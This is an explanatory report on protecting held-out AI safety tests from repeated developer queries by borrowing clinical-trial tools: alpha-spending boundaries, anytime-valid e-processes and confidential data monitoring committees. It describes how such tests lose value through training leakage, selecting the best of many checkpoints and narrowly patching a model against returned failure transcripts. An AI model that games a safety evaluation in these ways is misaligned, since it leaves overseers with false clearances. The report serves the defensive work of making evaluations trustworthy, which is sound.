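# Limiting Developers' Access to Held-Out AI Safety Tests with Interim-Analysis Rules from Clinical Trials

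## Why repeated use weakens a hidden safety test

A held-out safety test is a set of prompts or tasks for judging an AI model's safety that is kept out of the model's training and tuning. The idea comes from ordinary machine learning, where researchers split their data in two, let model builders use the training part however they like, and rank the resulting models on the test part. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, presents this split as the method on which the whole field depends. In a safety test, the hidden part might contain requests for help with a chemical weapon, or office tasks in which an AI agent has a chance to cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results on 17 such benchmarks from the testing company Gray Swan, keeps the items private so that they stay out of training and tuning.

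The custodian holds the hidden test items, runs them and decides what to tell the developer. It may be a government institute, an outside company or a separate team at the developer. A query is one run of a model on the held-out test that gives the developer some result. The model may be finished or a checkpoint, which is a version saved partway through training. Feedback is whatever the developer learns from a query, ranging from only a pass or fail to full transcripts.

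A limit of one query per model, ever, would be the simplest rule but hard to follow, because models and their safeguards change from version to version. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking both. A developer whose model fails will also want to fix it and try again, which everyone should want. The same hidden test therefore runs many times, and each run reveals a little about its contents.

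### What a pass should establish

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, separates what a model tends to do (its propensities) from what it can do when testers push it to its limits (its capabilities). A behaviour test checks whether the model does harm, such as giving a user a dangerous recipe on request. A capability test checks whether it could do harm, for example by writing working attack code when given tools, coaching and many attempts.

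A false clearance means passing a model whose true failure rate is at or above the allowed limit. In a behaviour test, a failure is a harmful response, so a false clearance passes a model that misbehaves too often. In a capability test, a failure is a dangerous task that the model completes, so a false clearance labels a capable model as incapable. Counting failures alone is a weaker safeguard in capability tests because, as Grey and Segerie point out, a test can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, since a better prompt might have brought the ability out. Repetition can also make a capability test more careful, as when a tester tries twenty ways of drawing out a dangerous skill and reports the highest score. But a developer who submits twenty checkpoints and reports the lowest score is selecting the result most likely to pass.

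Clinical trials describe such errors in standard statistical terms. The null hypothesis is the claim that statisticians assume is true until the data make it hard to believe. In a drug trial it is usually "the drug does not work". In a safety test it should be "the model is not safe enough", so that clearing the model requires evidence of safety. If the null hypothesis were "the model is safe", a tiny test would clear almost every model, because a handful of prompts rarely produces enough failures to disprove it. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and alpha is the largest chance of such an error that the designers will accept. In a safety test, alpha is the permitted chance of false clearance. Power is the chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis, which here means the chance that a model that is safe enough passes.

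Suppose a custodian holds 500 hidden prompts, drawn at random from a much larger population of prompts that matter. A model's true failure rate is the share of that population to which it would respond harmfully. The limit on this rate is 2%, and a model passes the test if it responds harmfully to four or fewer of the 500 prompts.

Four out of 500 is 0.8%, well below the limit, so that a model whose true failure rate is too high is unlikely to pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 2% will fail on ten prompts on average, but on fewer in some samples of 500. Its chance of four or fewer failures is about 2.8%, according to the binomial formula, which gives the chance of each possible number of failures. If the custodian allowed five failures, the model's chance of passing would be about 6.5%, above the 5% maximum that many fields tolerate.

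| True failure rate | Chance of passing one query |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% (the limit) | 2.8% |
| 3% | 0.08% |

Models worse than the limit pass even less often, so 2.8% is the worst case for a single query. The second row shows that a model with half the permitted failure rate, which is safe enough by the custodian's own standard, still fails the test more often than it passes. Even a developer acting in good faith will then suspect bad luck, correctly, and ask for another run.

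The example assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, which takes work in practice. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models on the prompts from five benchmarks of harmful behaviour, scoring each prompt set with every benchmark's method. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but the ranks of models with extra fine-tuning varied considerably with the choice of prompts and scoring method. The custodian in the example therefore fixes the scoring rule before the first query and does not change it afterwards.

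### Three ways a test loses value

**Training on the items.** If the hidden prompts or close copies of them get into the training data, even by accident, the model can learn the right responses to those prompts without learning anything more general. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a tester who uses the developer's own interface must send the full text of every item, which the developer can log. Public tests are even more exposed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that the company dropped this widely used coding benchmark because of training leakage and flaws in the tests themselves. OpenAI later reported that leading models' pass rate on the public part of the replacement it had recommended rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some or all of that rise may be real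 progress, but the scores alone can't show how much.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 test of safety filters, found that the filters did worse on newly written prompts than on published ones, which suggests they may have overfitted to the published ones. But the new prompts' purpose was also better hidden, so part of the drop may be due to their difficulty.

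Custodians can limit this route by hiding the test items from the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that used secure computing environments. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the developer could not see the prompts or responses, and the outside evaluators could not see the model's weights. Hiding the items leaves the other two routes open because both depend only on the results.

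**Choosing the best of several checkpoints.** Suppose a developer submits ten checkpoints, each with a true failure rate of exactly 2%. None of them should pass, but each has a 2.8% chance of passing anyway. If the ten results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − (1 − 0.028)^10, or about 25%. The developer could then release the checkpoint that passed and truthfully report that it passed a hidden test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the general effect the winner's curse. When the same data are used to pick the winner and to score it, the score can overstate how well the winner will do on fresh data.

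The ten results would not be independent, because all ten checkpoints are tested on the same 500 prompts. If the custodian draws an easy set, it is likely to be easy for all of them. Checkpoints from one training run have also learned mostly the same things, so they tend to fail on the same prompts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of overlap for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if they made their mistakes independently.

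This kind of correlation helps the custodian by making a false clearance less likely. In the extreme case, all ten checkpoints fail on exactly the same prompts, so they pass or fail together and the chance of a false clearance is 2.8%. For real checkpoints, the chance will usually be between 2.8% and 25%. Whatever the correlation, it cannot exceed 28%, the sum of the ten separate chances, a limit that statisticians call the union bound. The sum overstates the chance of at least one pass whenever two or more checkpoints can pass on the same draw, because it counts that draw more than once. The true chance would reach 28% only if no two checkpoints could ever pass on the same draw. The bound assumes that the developer chose all ten checkpoints before seeing any result.

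In practice, this sort of selection inflates scores less than textbooks imply, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). The researchers trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run, they picked the best of 30 random training configurations twice, once by its score on a separate validation set and once by its score on the test set. Picking on the test set raised the average score for all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, but for 35 of them the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

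If every model's score rises by about the same amount, a leaderboard's rankings stay the same. A safety test compares each model with a fixed limit, so the same rise lets more models pass. In the 500-prompt example, the pass mark is only 1.2 percentage points from the limit. The average gains that Fregonara and colleagues measured ranged from 0.08 to 2.81 points, but mostly on tasks with far higher error rates, so the sizes of those gains do not transfer directly.

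**Changing the model in response to results.** Suppose a model fails on ten of the 500 prompts and the custodian returns the transcripts. The developer trains the model to refuse six of those ten requests and submits it again. The model now fails on only four prompts and passes the test. If the training taught it nothing beyond those six requests, its failure rate across the whole population of prompts is still about 2%.

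A query of this sort, on a model that the developer chose or changed because of earlier feedback from the same test, is called an adaptive query. The 2.8% figure above does not apply here, because it holds for a model developed independently of the 500 prompts, and this model passed because of feedback from them. The 28% bound can fail for the same reason. Mania and colleagues describe how the possible error grows with the number of queries. When k models are chosen independently of a test with n items, the measured rates can differ from the true ones by on the order of √(log k / n). When the choice of models can depend on earlier results, a simple strategy can raise the error to the order of √(k/n). Going from 10 queries to 1,000 multiplies the first quantity by about 1.7 and the second by ten.

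This can happen even if the developer never sees transcripts or trains on the items. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of machine learning competitions, whose entrants submit a model, see how it does on a fixed holdout set, adjust it and submit again. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that frequent iteration against an evaluation using "interventions with many degrees of freedom" could have a similar effect to training on it directly.

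If the developer reads the ten failures, finds their common cause and removes it, the true failure rate falls and the later pass is deserved. But a narrow patch can produce the same score on the same 500 prompts, and the only way to distinguish it from a real repair is to test on prompts that weren't used to make the change.

The worst case rarely appears in the record. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where entrants resubmit against a public ranking while a separate test set, used only once, decides the final order. They found little substantial overfitting, which should lower estimates of the damage from casual reuse. The finding is weaker evidence about a developer who reads transcripts of a model's failures and needs to remove only six of those failures. Fregonara and colleagues also call the random search they studied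 a weak adaptive querier, because each configuration is chosen without using earlier results.

### The parallel with clinical trials

Clinical trials have a similar problem because their results accumulate patient by patient. Each analysis before the planned end, called an interim analysis, is another opportunity to mistake chance for a real effect, and a sponsor who sees early results may change the trial because of them. To limit false positives, trial designers use alpha spending, a rule fixed in advance that divides the permitted probability of a false positive among the analyses. They also use data monitoring committees, independent groups that see the interim results while the sponsor does not.

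Interim-analysis rules may not suit repeated queries to a hidden safety test. A drug normally stays the same between analyses, whereas a developer may have used the results of one query to rebuild the model before the next.

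## How trials divide their error allowance among interim looks

### Why repeated looks inflate error

A trial that compares a drug with a placebo is usually judged by a test statistic, Z, which is the difference between the two groups of patients divided by the amount that difference typically varies by chance. If the drug does nothing, Z has a 5% chance of falling above 1.96 or below −1.96. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the drug does nothing, so a Z of 1.96 has a p-value of 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

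That 5% holds for a single analysis. Suppose the investigators calculate Z after each fifth of the patients and stop as soon as it passes 1.96 in either direction. A useless drug now has five chances to produce a significant result. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969) that the total chance of a false positive is about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. With independent tests, it would be 23% after five and 40% after ten. The chance is lower for repeated looks because each look includes all the earlier data, so their results tend to agree, much as checkpoints tested on the same prompts tend to pass or fail together.

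Early results are also unstable. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which 30% of patients would recover whichever treatment they received. With 143 patients in each group, 29 had recovered in one and 45 in the other, and the p-value was 4.2%. The same gap of 16 patients at the planned end, with about 355 in each group, would have given a p-value of 21%. Investigators who stopped at the first significant result would have reported an effect that did not exist.

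The simplest repair is to use the same stricter threshold at every look. The statistician Klim McPherson explained this to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. According to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025), the note showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks brings the total chance of a false positive back to 5%.

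### Group sequential designs

Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, turned this idea into a trial design that analyses patients in equal groups. It works as follows:

1. Before the trial, the designers fix the main question, the total alpha, the maximum number of patients and the number of looks.
2. They calculate a boundary for each look, which is a value of Z beyond which the trial can stop. They choose the boundaries so that a useless drug's total chance of crossing any of them equals alpha.
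3. After each group of patients, a statistician recalculates Z from all the patients so far.
4. If Z is past the boundary, the trial can stop and reject the null hypothesis. Otherwise it goes on to the next group.
5. If Z has not crossed a boundary by the last look, the trial ends without rejecting the null hypothesis.

The second step depends on how strongly the looks overlap. Let Z\*(j) be the test statistic from group j alone. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the statistic at look k as

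Z(k) = [Z\*(1) + … + Z\*(k)] / √k

If the drug does nothing, the separate Z\* values are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and the correlation between the cumulative results at an earlier look j and a later look k is √(j/k). This correlation is 0.89 for looks four and five but only 0.45 for looks one and five. A computer uses these correlations to calculate the chance that the results first cross a boundary at each look, and adjusts the boundaries until these chances add up to alpha.

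Many sets of boundaries meet that condition. Pocock's are the same at every look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that start very high and fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of looks so far. For five looks and a total alpha of 5%, counting both directions, the two sets are as follows, with p-values calculated from the unrounded boundaries.

| Look | Pocock boundary for Z | p-value | O'Brien-Fleming boundary for Z | p-value |
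|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Five thresholds of 1.6% add up to 8%, but the total chance of error is still 5% because each look includes the data from earlier looks. Dividing 5% by five would give 1% per look. Spotify, which runs more than 10,000 product experiments a year, calls that approach valid but crude in *What is Alpha Spending?*, because it ignores the overlap and so loses statistical power.

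Pocock's boundaries make early stopping easy but set a strict threshold for the last look. A trial that reaches its end with a p-value of 3% succeeds under O'Brien-Fleming but fails under Pocock. A Pocock design needs more patients to make up for the lost power. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* (2025) reanalysed a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and found that a Pocock-type design would need 838 patients, compared with 702 for an O'Brien-Fleming-type design.

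O'Brien-Fleming boundaries reduce power only slightly but rarely stop a trial early. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), a software manual, gives examples in which the drug has a real effect and the trial has a 90% chance of detecting it. With O'Brien-Fleming-type boundaries, the trial has a 0.03% chance of stopping at the first of five looks and a 10% chance of stopping by the second. With Pocock-type boundaries, those chances are 23% and 49%. The comparison is rough because the Pocock example tests for an effect in one direction, while the O'Brien-Fleming example tests for an effect in either direction.

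Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial in which the choice of rule determined whether the trial stopped early. It compared standard care with standard care plus mechanical clot removal. Its plan allowed an early stop if the one-sided p-value was below 1.25% once a quarter of the patients had completed follow-up. The trial stopped at that look, after 174 of 690 planned patients, with a p-value of 0.4%. Even with a total one-sided alpha of 5%, an O'Brien-Fleming-type rule would have set the threshold at about 0.009%, and the trial would have continued.

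DeMets and Lan nevertheless report that O'Brien-Fleming boundaries gained considerable appeal. Early results can be unreliable because the first patients in a trial are not always like the later ones, and with few events the groups may not yet be balanced. Richard Peto and colleagues suggested a simpler rule, with a boundary of about 3.5 at every interim look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end. The interim boundary is so strict that the total error stays close to 5%.

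### Spending functions

Both sets of boundaries assume that the number of looks is known in advance and that the same amount of data arrives between them. These assumptions proved awkward in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which gave propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack. Its monitoring board planned seven meetings and used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. At the sixth meeting, in October 1981, Z for the difference in deaths was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and after much discussion the board stopped the trial almost a year early.

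Critics then pointed out that the board had scheduled its meetings by calendar date. Total deaths at the six meetings were 56, 77, 126, 177, 247 and 318, so the number of new deaths between meetings varied widely. It was also unclear what the boundaries would have been if the board had added a meeting, as it might well have wanted to do between the fifth and sixth.

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, solved both problems by fixing the rate at which a trial uses up its alpha. They measured a trial's progress by the share of its planned information collected so far, now called the information fraction, t. When the outcome is an average, such as average blood pressure, t is the number of patients observed divided by the number planned. When the outcome is survival, t is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end.

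The expected total used to calculate the fraction of information collected can be uncertain. The designers of the heart attack trial expected 628 deaths, but later data suggested the total would be about 400. The 318 deaths at the sixth meeting were 51% of the information by the original estimate and about 80% by the later one. The trial was 83% complete by calendar time.

A spending function α\*(t) gives the total alpha that the trial may have used by the time it reaches information fraction t. It starts at zero, never falls and reaches the full alpha when t = 1. Lan and DeMets gave one function that produces boundaries close to O'Brien and Fleming's:

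α\*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z / √t)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. Another function produces boundaries close to Pocock's:

α\*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Both formulas are for a one-sided test. For a two-sided test at 5%, designers apply them to each side with α = 2.5%. Halfway through such a trial, the O'Brien-Fleming-type function has released about 6% of α, and the Pocock-type function has released 62%.

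Suppose a trial using the O'Brien-Fleming-type function planned five looks, at information fractions of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The boundaries for that schedule would have been 4.88, 3.36, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03. But recruitment is uneven and meetings are delayed, so the trial has four looks instead, at 10%, 40%, 75% and 100%. The software manual gives the boundaries for those four looks.

| Information fraction | Total alpha released | New alpha at this look | Boundary for Z |
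|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 6.99 |
| 40% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 3.36 |
| 75% | 1.93% | 1.85% | 2.34 |
| 100% | 5.00% | 3.07% | 2.01 |

At the third look, the formula sets the total alpha at 1.93%. The trial has already used 0.08%, which leaves 1.85%. The software then searches for the boundary that gives a useless drug a 1.85% chance of staying inside the first two boundaries and then crossing the third. The calculation uses only past and present looks, so nobody needs to know when the next look will be, or whether there will be one before the end. The change of schedule alters the number of patients needed for 90% power by less than 1%.

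If the investigators skip a look, the alpha it would have used remains available for later looks. *Spending functions*, a chapter in the gsDesign software manual, gives an example in which a trial skips the fourth of its five looks. The boundary at the last look falls a little, and the power rises from 90% to 90.4%.

Investigators could abuse this flexibility by scheduling extra looks whenever Z comes close to the boundary. In studies reviewed by DeMets and Lan, more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend had very little effect on the total error when the trial used standard spending functions. In the worst case that statisticians could construct, deliberate abuse could double the total error, but only with unusual spending functions.

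### Stopping for futility

A trial may also stop because it is unlikely to succeed. Designers can set a futility boundary with a second spending function, which divides the permitted chance of missing a real effect (the type II error, or one minus the power) among the looks. They can also use conditional power, the chance of a significant result at the planned end given the data so far. Calculating it requires an assumption about how well the drug will work in the remaining patients, for example as well as the designers originally hoped, as well as it has so far, or not at all. According to Ciolino and colleagues, the usual threshold for stopping is a conditional power of 10% to 20%.

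SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke, planned to enroll 1,400 patients and take four interim looks. The trial could stop for futility if the p-value was at least 0.949 at the first look, 0.896 at the second, 0.652 at the third or 0.293 at the fourth. It stopped after the fourth look, with 1,151 patients enrolled. Of the patients under intensive control, 20.5% had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% under standard control.

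Stopping for futility can't create a false positive, because the trial ends without claiming an effect, but it can reduce power. If the futility rule is binding, meaning the trial must stop when it crosses the futility boundary, the designers can slightly lower the efficacy boundary, which a successful drug has to cross. This keeps to the total alpha because the rule stops some trials of useless drugs that would later have crossed the efficacy boundary by chance. If the monitoring committee overrules the futility boundary and continues the trial, the chance of a false positive rises above the planned level.

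Under a non-binding rule, the designers calculate the efficacy boundary as though the trial will never stop for futility, so the error limit holds whether or not the committee follows the futility boundary. In the gsDesign example, the chance of a false positive is 2.43% if the committee ignores the futility boundary and 2.27% if it follows it, both within the permitted 2.5%. The efficacy boundary must be slightly stricter than it would be under a binding rule. SHINE's rule was non-binding.

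The shape of the futility boundary can determine whether a trial stops early. The myeloma reanalysis measured the outcome as a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which patients on one treatment relapsed or died divided by the rate on the other. At the second look, the observed ratio under the Pocock-type design was 0.88, above the futility limit of 0.85, so the trial would have stopped. Under the O'Brien-Fleming-type design, the observed ratio was 0.87, below the limit of 0.88, so the trial would have continued.

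### Tests that allow a look at any time

A spending function still needs a planned end, because the denominator of the information fraction is the planned total. Anytime-valid inference is a newer group of methods that need neither a planned end nor a schedule. An ordinary p-value can't be used this way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who checks one continuously is certain to see a significant result eventually, even when the null hypothesis is true.

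The replacement is the e-value, a number calculated from the data that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Statisticians often explain it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each observation, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. No strategy makes money on average in a fair game, so a gambler who gets rich has evidence that the null hypothesis is false. An e-process is a running e-value whose average stays at or below 1 if the null hypothesis is true, whenever the gambler decides to stop.

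Under Ville's inequality, an e-process has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α if the null hypothesis is true, so a test can reject the null when the e-process reaches that value. With α at 5%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who planned to stop at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit covers all looks combined, so an investigator can look after each observation and stop for any reason.

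In the 500-prompt safety test, the null hypothesis is that the model's true failure rate is at least 2%. Suppose the custodian bets that it is 0.5%. The custodian then multiplies the wealth by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, after each harmless response and by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25, after each harmful one. If the true failure rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1, so the bet is fair. The model passes when the wealth reaches 20.

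A model with no failures passes after 198 prompts. With one failure it needs 290 prompts, with two 382, and with three 475. With four it would need 567, more than the custodian has, although a model with four failures passes the original test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has about an 83% chance of passing within the 500 prompts, compared with 89% in the original test. A model at the 2% limit has about a 4.1% chance, compared with 2.8%. Both figures are worse, but the custodian can reach a decision sooner and stop at any prompt. The model with the 0.5% failure rate has about a 60% chance of passing within the first 290 prompts.

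Zhou and colleagues apply e-processes to a harder problem, in which an auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. The auditor tests two null hypotheses at once. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means the system is not robust. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a set number of questions, and rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

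They prove three main results:

- If the auditor stops when either e-process reaches 1/α, the chance of a wrong rejection is at most α, however the auditor chooses the questions. The two tests need no further correction, because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true.
- No anytime-valid test of the auditor's null can do better than chance before the set number of questions is up. A system cannot earn an early pass, since the auditor might still have found a weakness.
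- If the auditor is good enough to home in on a failure mode whenever one exists, then as the number of questions grows, passing the audit becomes equivalent to having no failure mode.

Their main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions. The researchers simulated an AI system's accuracy on them, in some cases with a weakness in chemistry, and set the threshold at 85%. They ran each setting 100 times with at most 250 questions and an alpha of 5%. When the system had no weakness, none of the methods falsely reported one. When it had one, adaptive auditors found it far more often than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance. An auditor who already knew the weak area needed only about 15 to 25 questions.

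In another experiment, they audited a real language-model system that extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The version of the test that adjusted its bets as it learned had the highest power of the adaptive methods.

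These results support using anytime-valid tests to find faults. They give less support to using them to clear a model, because in the simulations auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness. Zhou and colleagues call those passes mathematically correct, since the systems had passed those specific audits, but warn that readers could mistake them for proof of robustness. The null hypothesis is also the reverse of the one a safety test needs, so the 5% limit applies to false accusations, not false clearances.

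### What the theory assumes

Spending functions and e-processes let investigators choose quite freely when to look at the data, and Zhou and colleagues extend that freedom to which questions to ask. But what is being tested must stay the same. The formula for Z(k) assumes that every group of patients contributes a value with the same average, which is reasonable only if all of them receive the same treatment. The values must also be independent, so each group must consist of new patients. DeMets and Lan add that investigators must state the main question before they begin.

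| Premise | In a trial | In a reused safety test |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed treatment | Patients in the treatment group all receive the same drug | Broken when a query involves a new checkpoint |
| One fixed hypothesis | The main question stays the same from start to finish | Partly kept: the 2% limit and the scoring rule can stay fixed, but each new checkpoint has its own failure rate |
| New data at each look | Each look adds new patients | Broken: each query uses the same 500 prompts |
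| Results that do not alter the treatment | The drug stays the same whatever the interim results | Broken when the developer uses feedback to change the model |

A custodian could at least check whether the model has changed. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents an anytime-valid test that compares a model's responses with those of an earlier version. Under weak assumptions, the test is guaranteed to detect a difference in the behaviour it measures if given enough responses, and it limits false alarms. If it detected a change, the custodian would know that the earlier results belong to a different model, although this would not restore the premise.

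All four premises can hold within a single query. If the custodian runs one frozen model through the 500 prompts in random order and tells the developer nothing until the end, each batch provides new data about the same model, and the custodian can use either a spending function or an e-process to decide when to stop. But once the custodian has used all 500 prompts, the information fraction is already 100%, and running them again on a changed model in the next query adds no new prompts to the sample.

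## How monitoring committees keep interim results from sponsors

### Why a stopping boundary is not enough

A stopping boundary holds a trial's false positive rate to alpha only if interim results don't otherwise change how the trial is run. People who know the results may act on them, so a trial also needs a rule about who can see them. Large trials usually reserve the comparison between treatment groups for the data monitoring committee, which advises the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) on whether to continue.

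Knowledge of interim results can damage a trial even if nobody cheats. Suppose the doctors running a trial hear that, a third of the way through, patients on the new drug are doing only slightly better than patients on the placebo. This is weak evidence, but some doctors will take it to mean that the drug doesn't work. They may recruit fewer patients or different ones, and patients already in the trial may skip doses or drop out. The FDA (the US Food and Drug Administration) has published E20, a draft international guideline on adaptive designs, in which interim results can change the rest of the trial under rules set in advance. E20 describes the effects of knowing interim results as "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for".

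A sponsor who sees interim results can do more damage than a doctor who sees them, because the sponsor controls the trial's plan. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives the example of a sponsor who, because of outside developments, is considering changing the main outcome or ending recruitment in one subgroup. If the sponsor already knows the results for that outcome or subgroup, the change introduces a bias that nobody can measure or correct. Sponsors also have reason to use early results in business decisions, such as whether to build a factory or start the next trial.

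A sponsor who hasn't seen the interim results has more freedom to change the trial. Many trials last for years, and in that time regulators may approve a rival drug or another trial may report its findings. The sponsor can then revise the plan without critics suspecting that interim results drove the revision. The FDA staff who evaluate requests to change a trial generally don't know the interim results either.

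Someone has to see a trial's interim results. Hiding them from everyone would be simpler but dangerous. In a trial of a diabetes drug, for example, some patients will have heart attacks whether or not they take the drug, so a doctor can't attribute any single heart attack to it. An excess would show up only when the groups are compared, and that has to happen while there is still time to protect the patients.

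Few researchers have compared trials run with and without confidential monitoring. In the best-known study, published in 1987, Green, Fleming and O'Fallon compared cancer trials from a research network that used monitoring committees with similar trials from a network that shared interim results with its doctors. Falling recruitment and premature endings were more common where the doctors saw the results. But the two networks may have differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of confidentiality. The case for confidentiality therefore rests largely on reasoning about incentives and on experience with particular trials.

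### Where the rules come from

A group of outside experts proposed the idea of a formal monitoring committee to the US National Heart Institute in 1967, in a report later known as the Greenberg report. They reasoned that someone had to monitor results for the sake of patients, but that people closely involved in a trial might not judge its results objectively. Government agencies adopted such committees first, and drug companies began to use them widely in the 1990s.

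The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, issued its statistical guideline E9 in 1998. E9 covers interim analyses and monitoring committees, and the E20 draft still builds on it. FDA cited E9 in 2006 when it called the confidentiality of interim comparisons a central tenet of clinical trials.

FDA's 2006 guidance is advice to sponsors. US regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials in which researchers may treat patients without their consent. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), FDA's proposed revision, is somewhat stricter. For example, both versions describe the reasoning behind the Greenberg report, but only the revision adds that people close to a trial should not see unblinded data, meaning results that identify the treatment groups.

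In July 2026, FDA still listed the 2006 guidance as final and marked the revision as a draft not in effect. ICH released E20 for comment in June 2025, and it was still a draft a year later. The guideline ICH finalized at its June 2026 assembly was instead an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*.

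### How a committee works

The sponsor usually appoints the committee and pays its members, so the committee is never fully independent. It may have as few as three people. Most committees include doctors who specialise in the disease and at least one statistician, and those for high-risk trials may also include an ethicist. FDA advises against appointing anyone who has a financial stake in the result or recruits patients for the trial. It also warns about people with strong views on the treatment, who may have an "intellectual" conflict of interest. FDA's 2024 draft guidance extends the financial rule to ties with the sponsor's direct competitors. If sponsors applied these rules too strictly, they would exclude many of the people who know most about the disease, since most experts have worked with someone in the field.

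**The charter.** The committee works under a written charter, which the sponsor or the committee itself may draft. All members should agree to it before the first interim analysis and ideally before the first patient enrols. Under the 2024 draft, it should cover at least:

- who sits on the committee, how the sponsor checks for conflicts of interest and how members join or leave
- when the committee meets, how many members must attend and who may be present for each part of a meeting
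- which interim analyses it will receive, and when
- who prepares the unblinded reports, who else may see them and how everyone will keep them confidential

The charter should also state that the committee has no role in redesigning the trial after seeing unblinded data. It can recommend changes that protect patients or that the plan already allows, but other changes should come from people who have not seen the results.

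Someone has to combine the patient records with the list of who received which treatment. Traditionally, the statistician who designed the trial did this and then reported to the committee. But this statistician also attends the sponsor's planning meetings. If colleagues discuss a change to the trial, any opinion the statistician gives will reflect the interim results, and the FDA warns that even a facial expression might reveal them.

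FDA therefore favours a statistician from outside the company who has no part in running the trial. Under the E20 draft, an independent group with no committee members would fill this role. An outsider may know the trial less well, however, and is still paid by the sponsor. FDA also acknowledged in 2006 that the traditional arrangement had mostly worked well, with problems arising in the infrequent cases where someone wanted to change a trial midway.

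The statistician's report may label the groups A and B so that a lost copy doesn't reveal which group received the drug. FDA treats even these coded results as unblinded. It also recommends that committee members have access to the key, because they need it to weigh the drug's benefits against its harms.

A typical monitoring committee meeting begins with an open session, which the sponsor, the trial's doctors and FDA staff may attend. They discuss recruitment, dropouts, late data and other matters that do not require comparing the groups. The sponsor can also tell the committee about new findings from elsewhere. Everyone except the committee and its statistician then leaves, and the committee considers the results by group in a closed session. If a sponsor insists on attending the closed session, FDA recommends that the committee be able to meet alone afterwards.

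| Who | What they normally see during the trial |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and steering committee | Recruitment, dropouts and other data for all patients combined |
| Panel that decides whether an event, such as a stroke, counts towards the main outcome | Individual cases, without the treatment each patient received |
| Independent statistician | All the data needed to compare the groups |
| Data monitoring committee | Benefits and harms by group |

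After the closed session, the committee may meet the sponsor again to pass on its recommendation. If it wants no changes, its written report can be as short as "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." The committee keeps separate minutes of the closed session and normally releases them only after the trial ends. FDA can then ask for the minutes and the data behind each interim analysis, so it can check what the committee knew when it made each recommendation.

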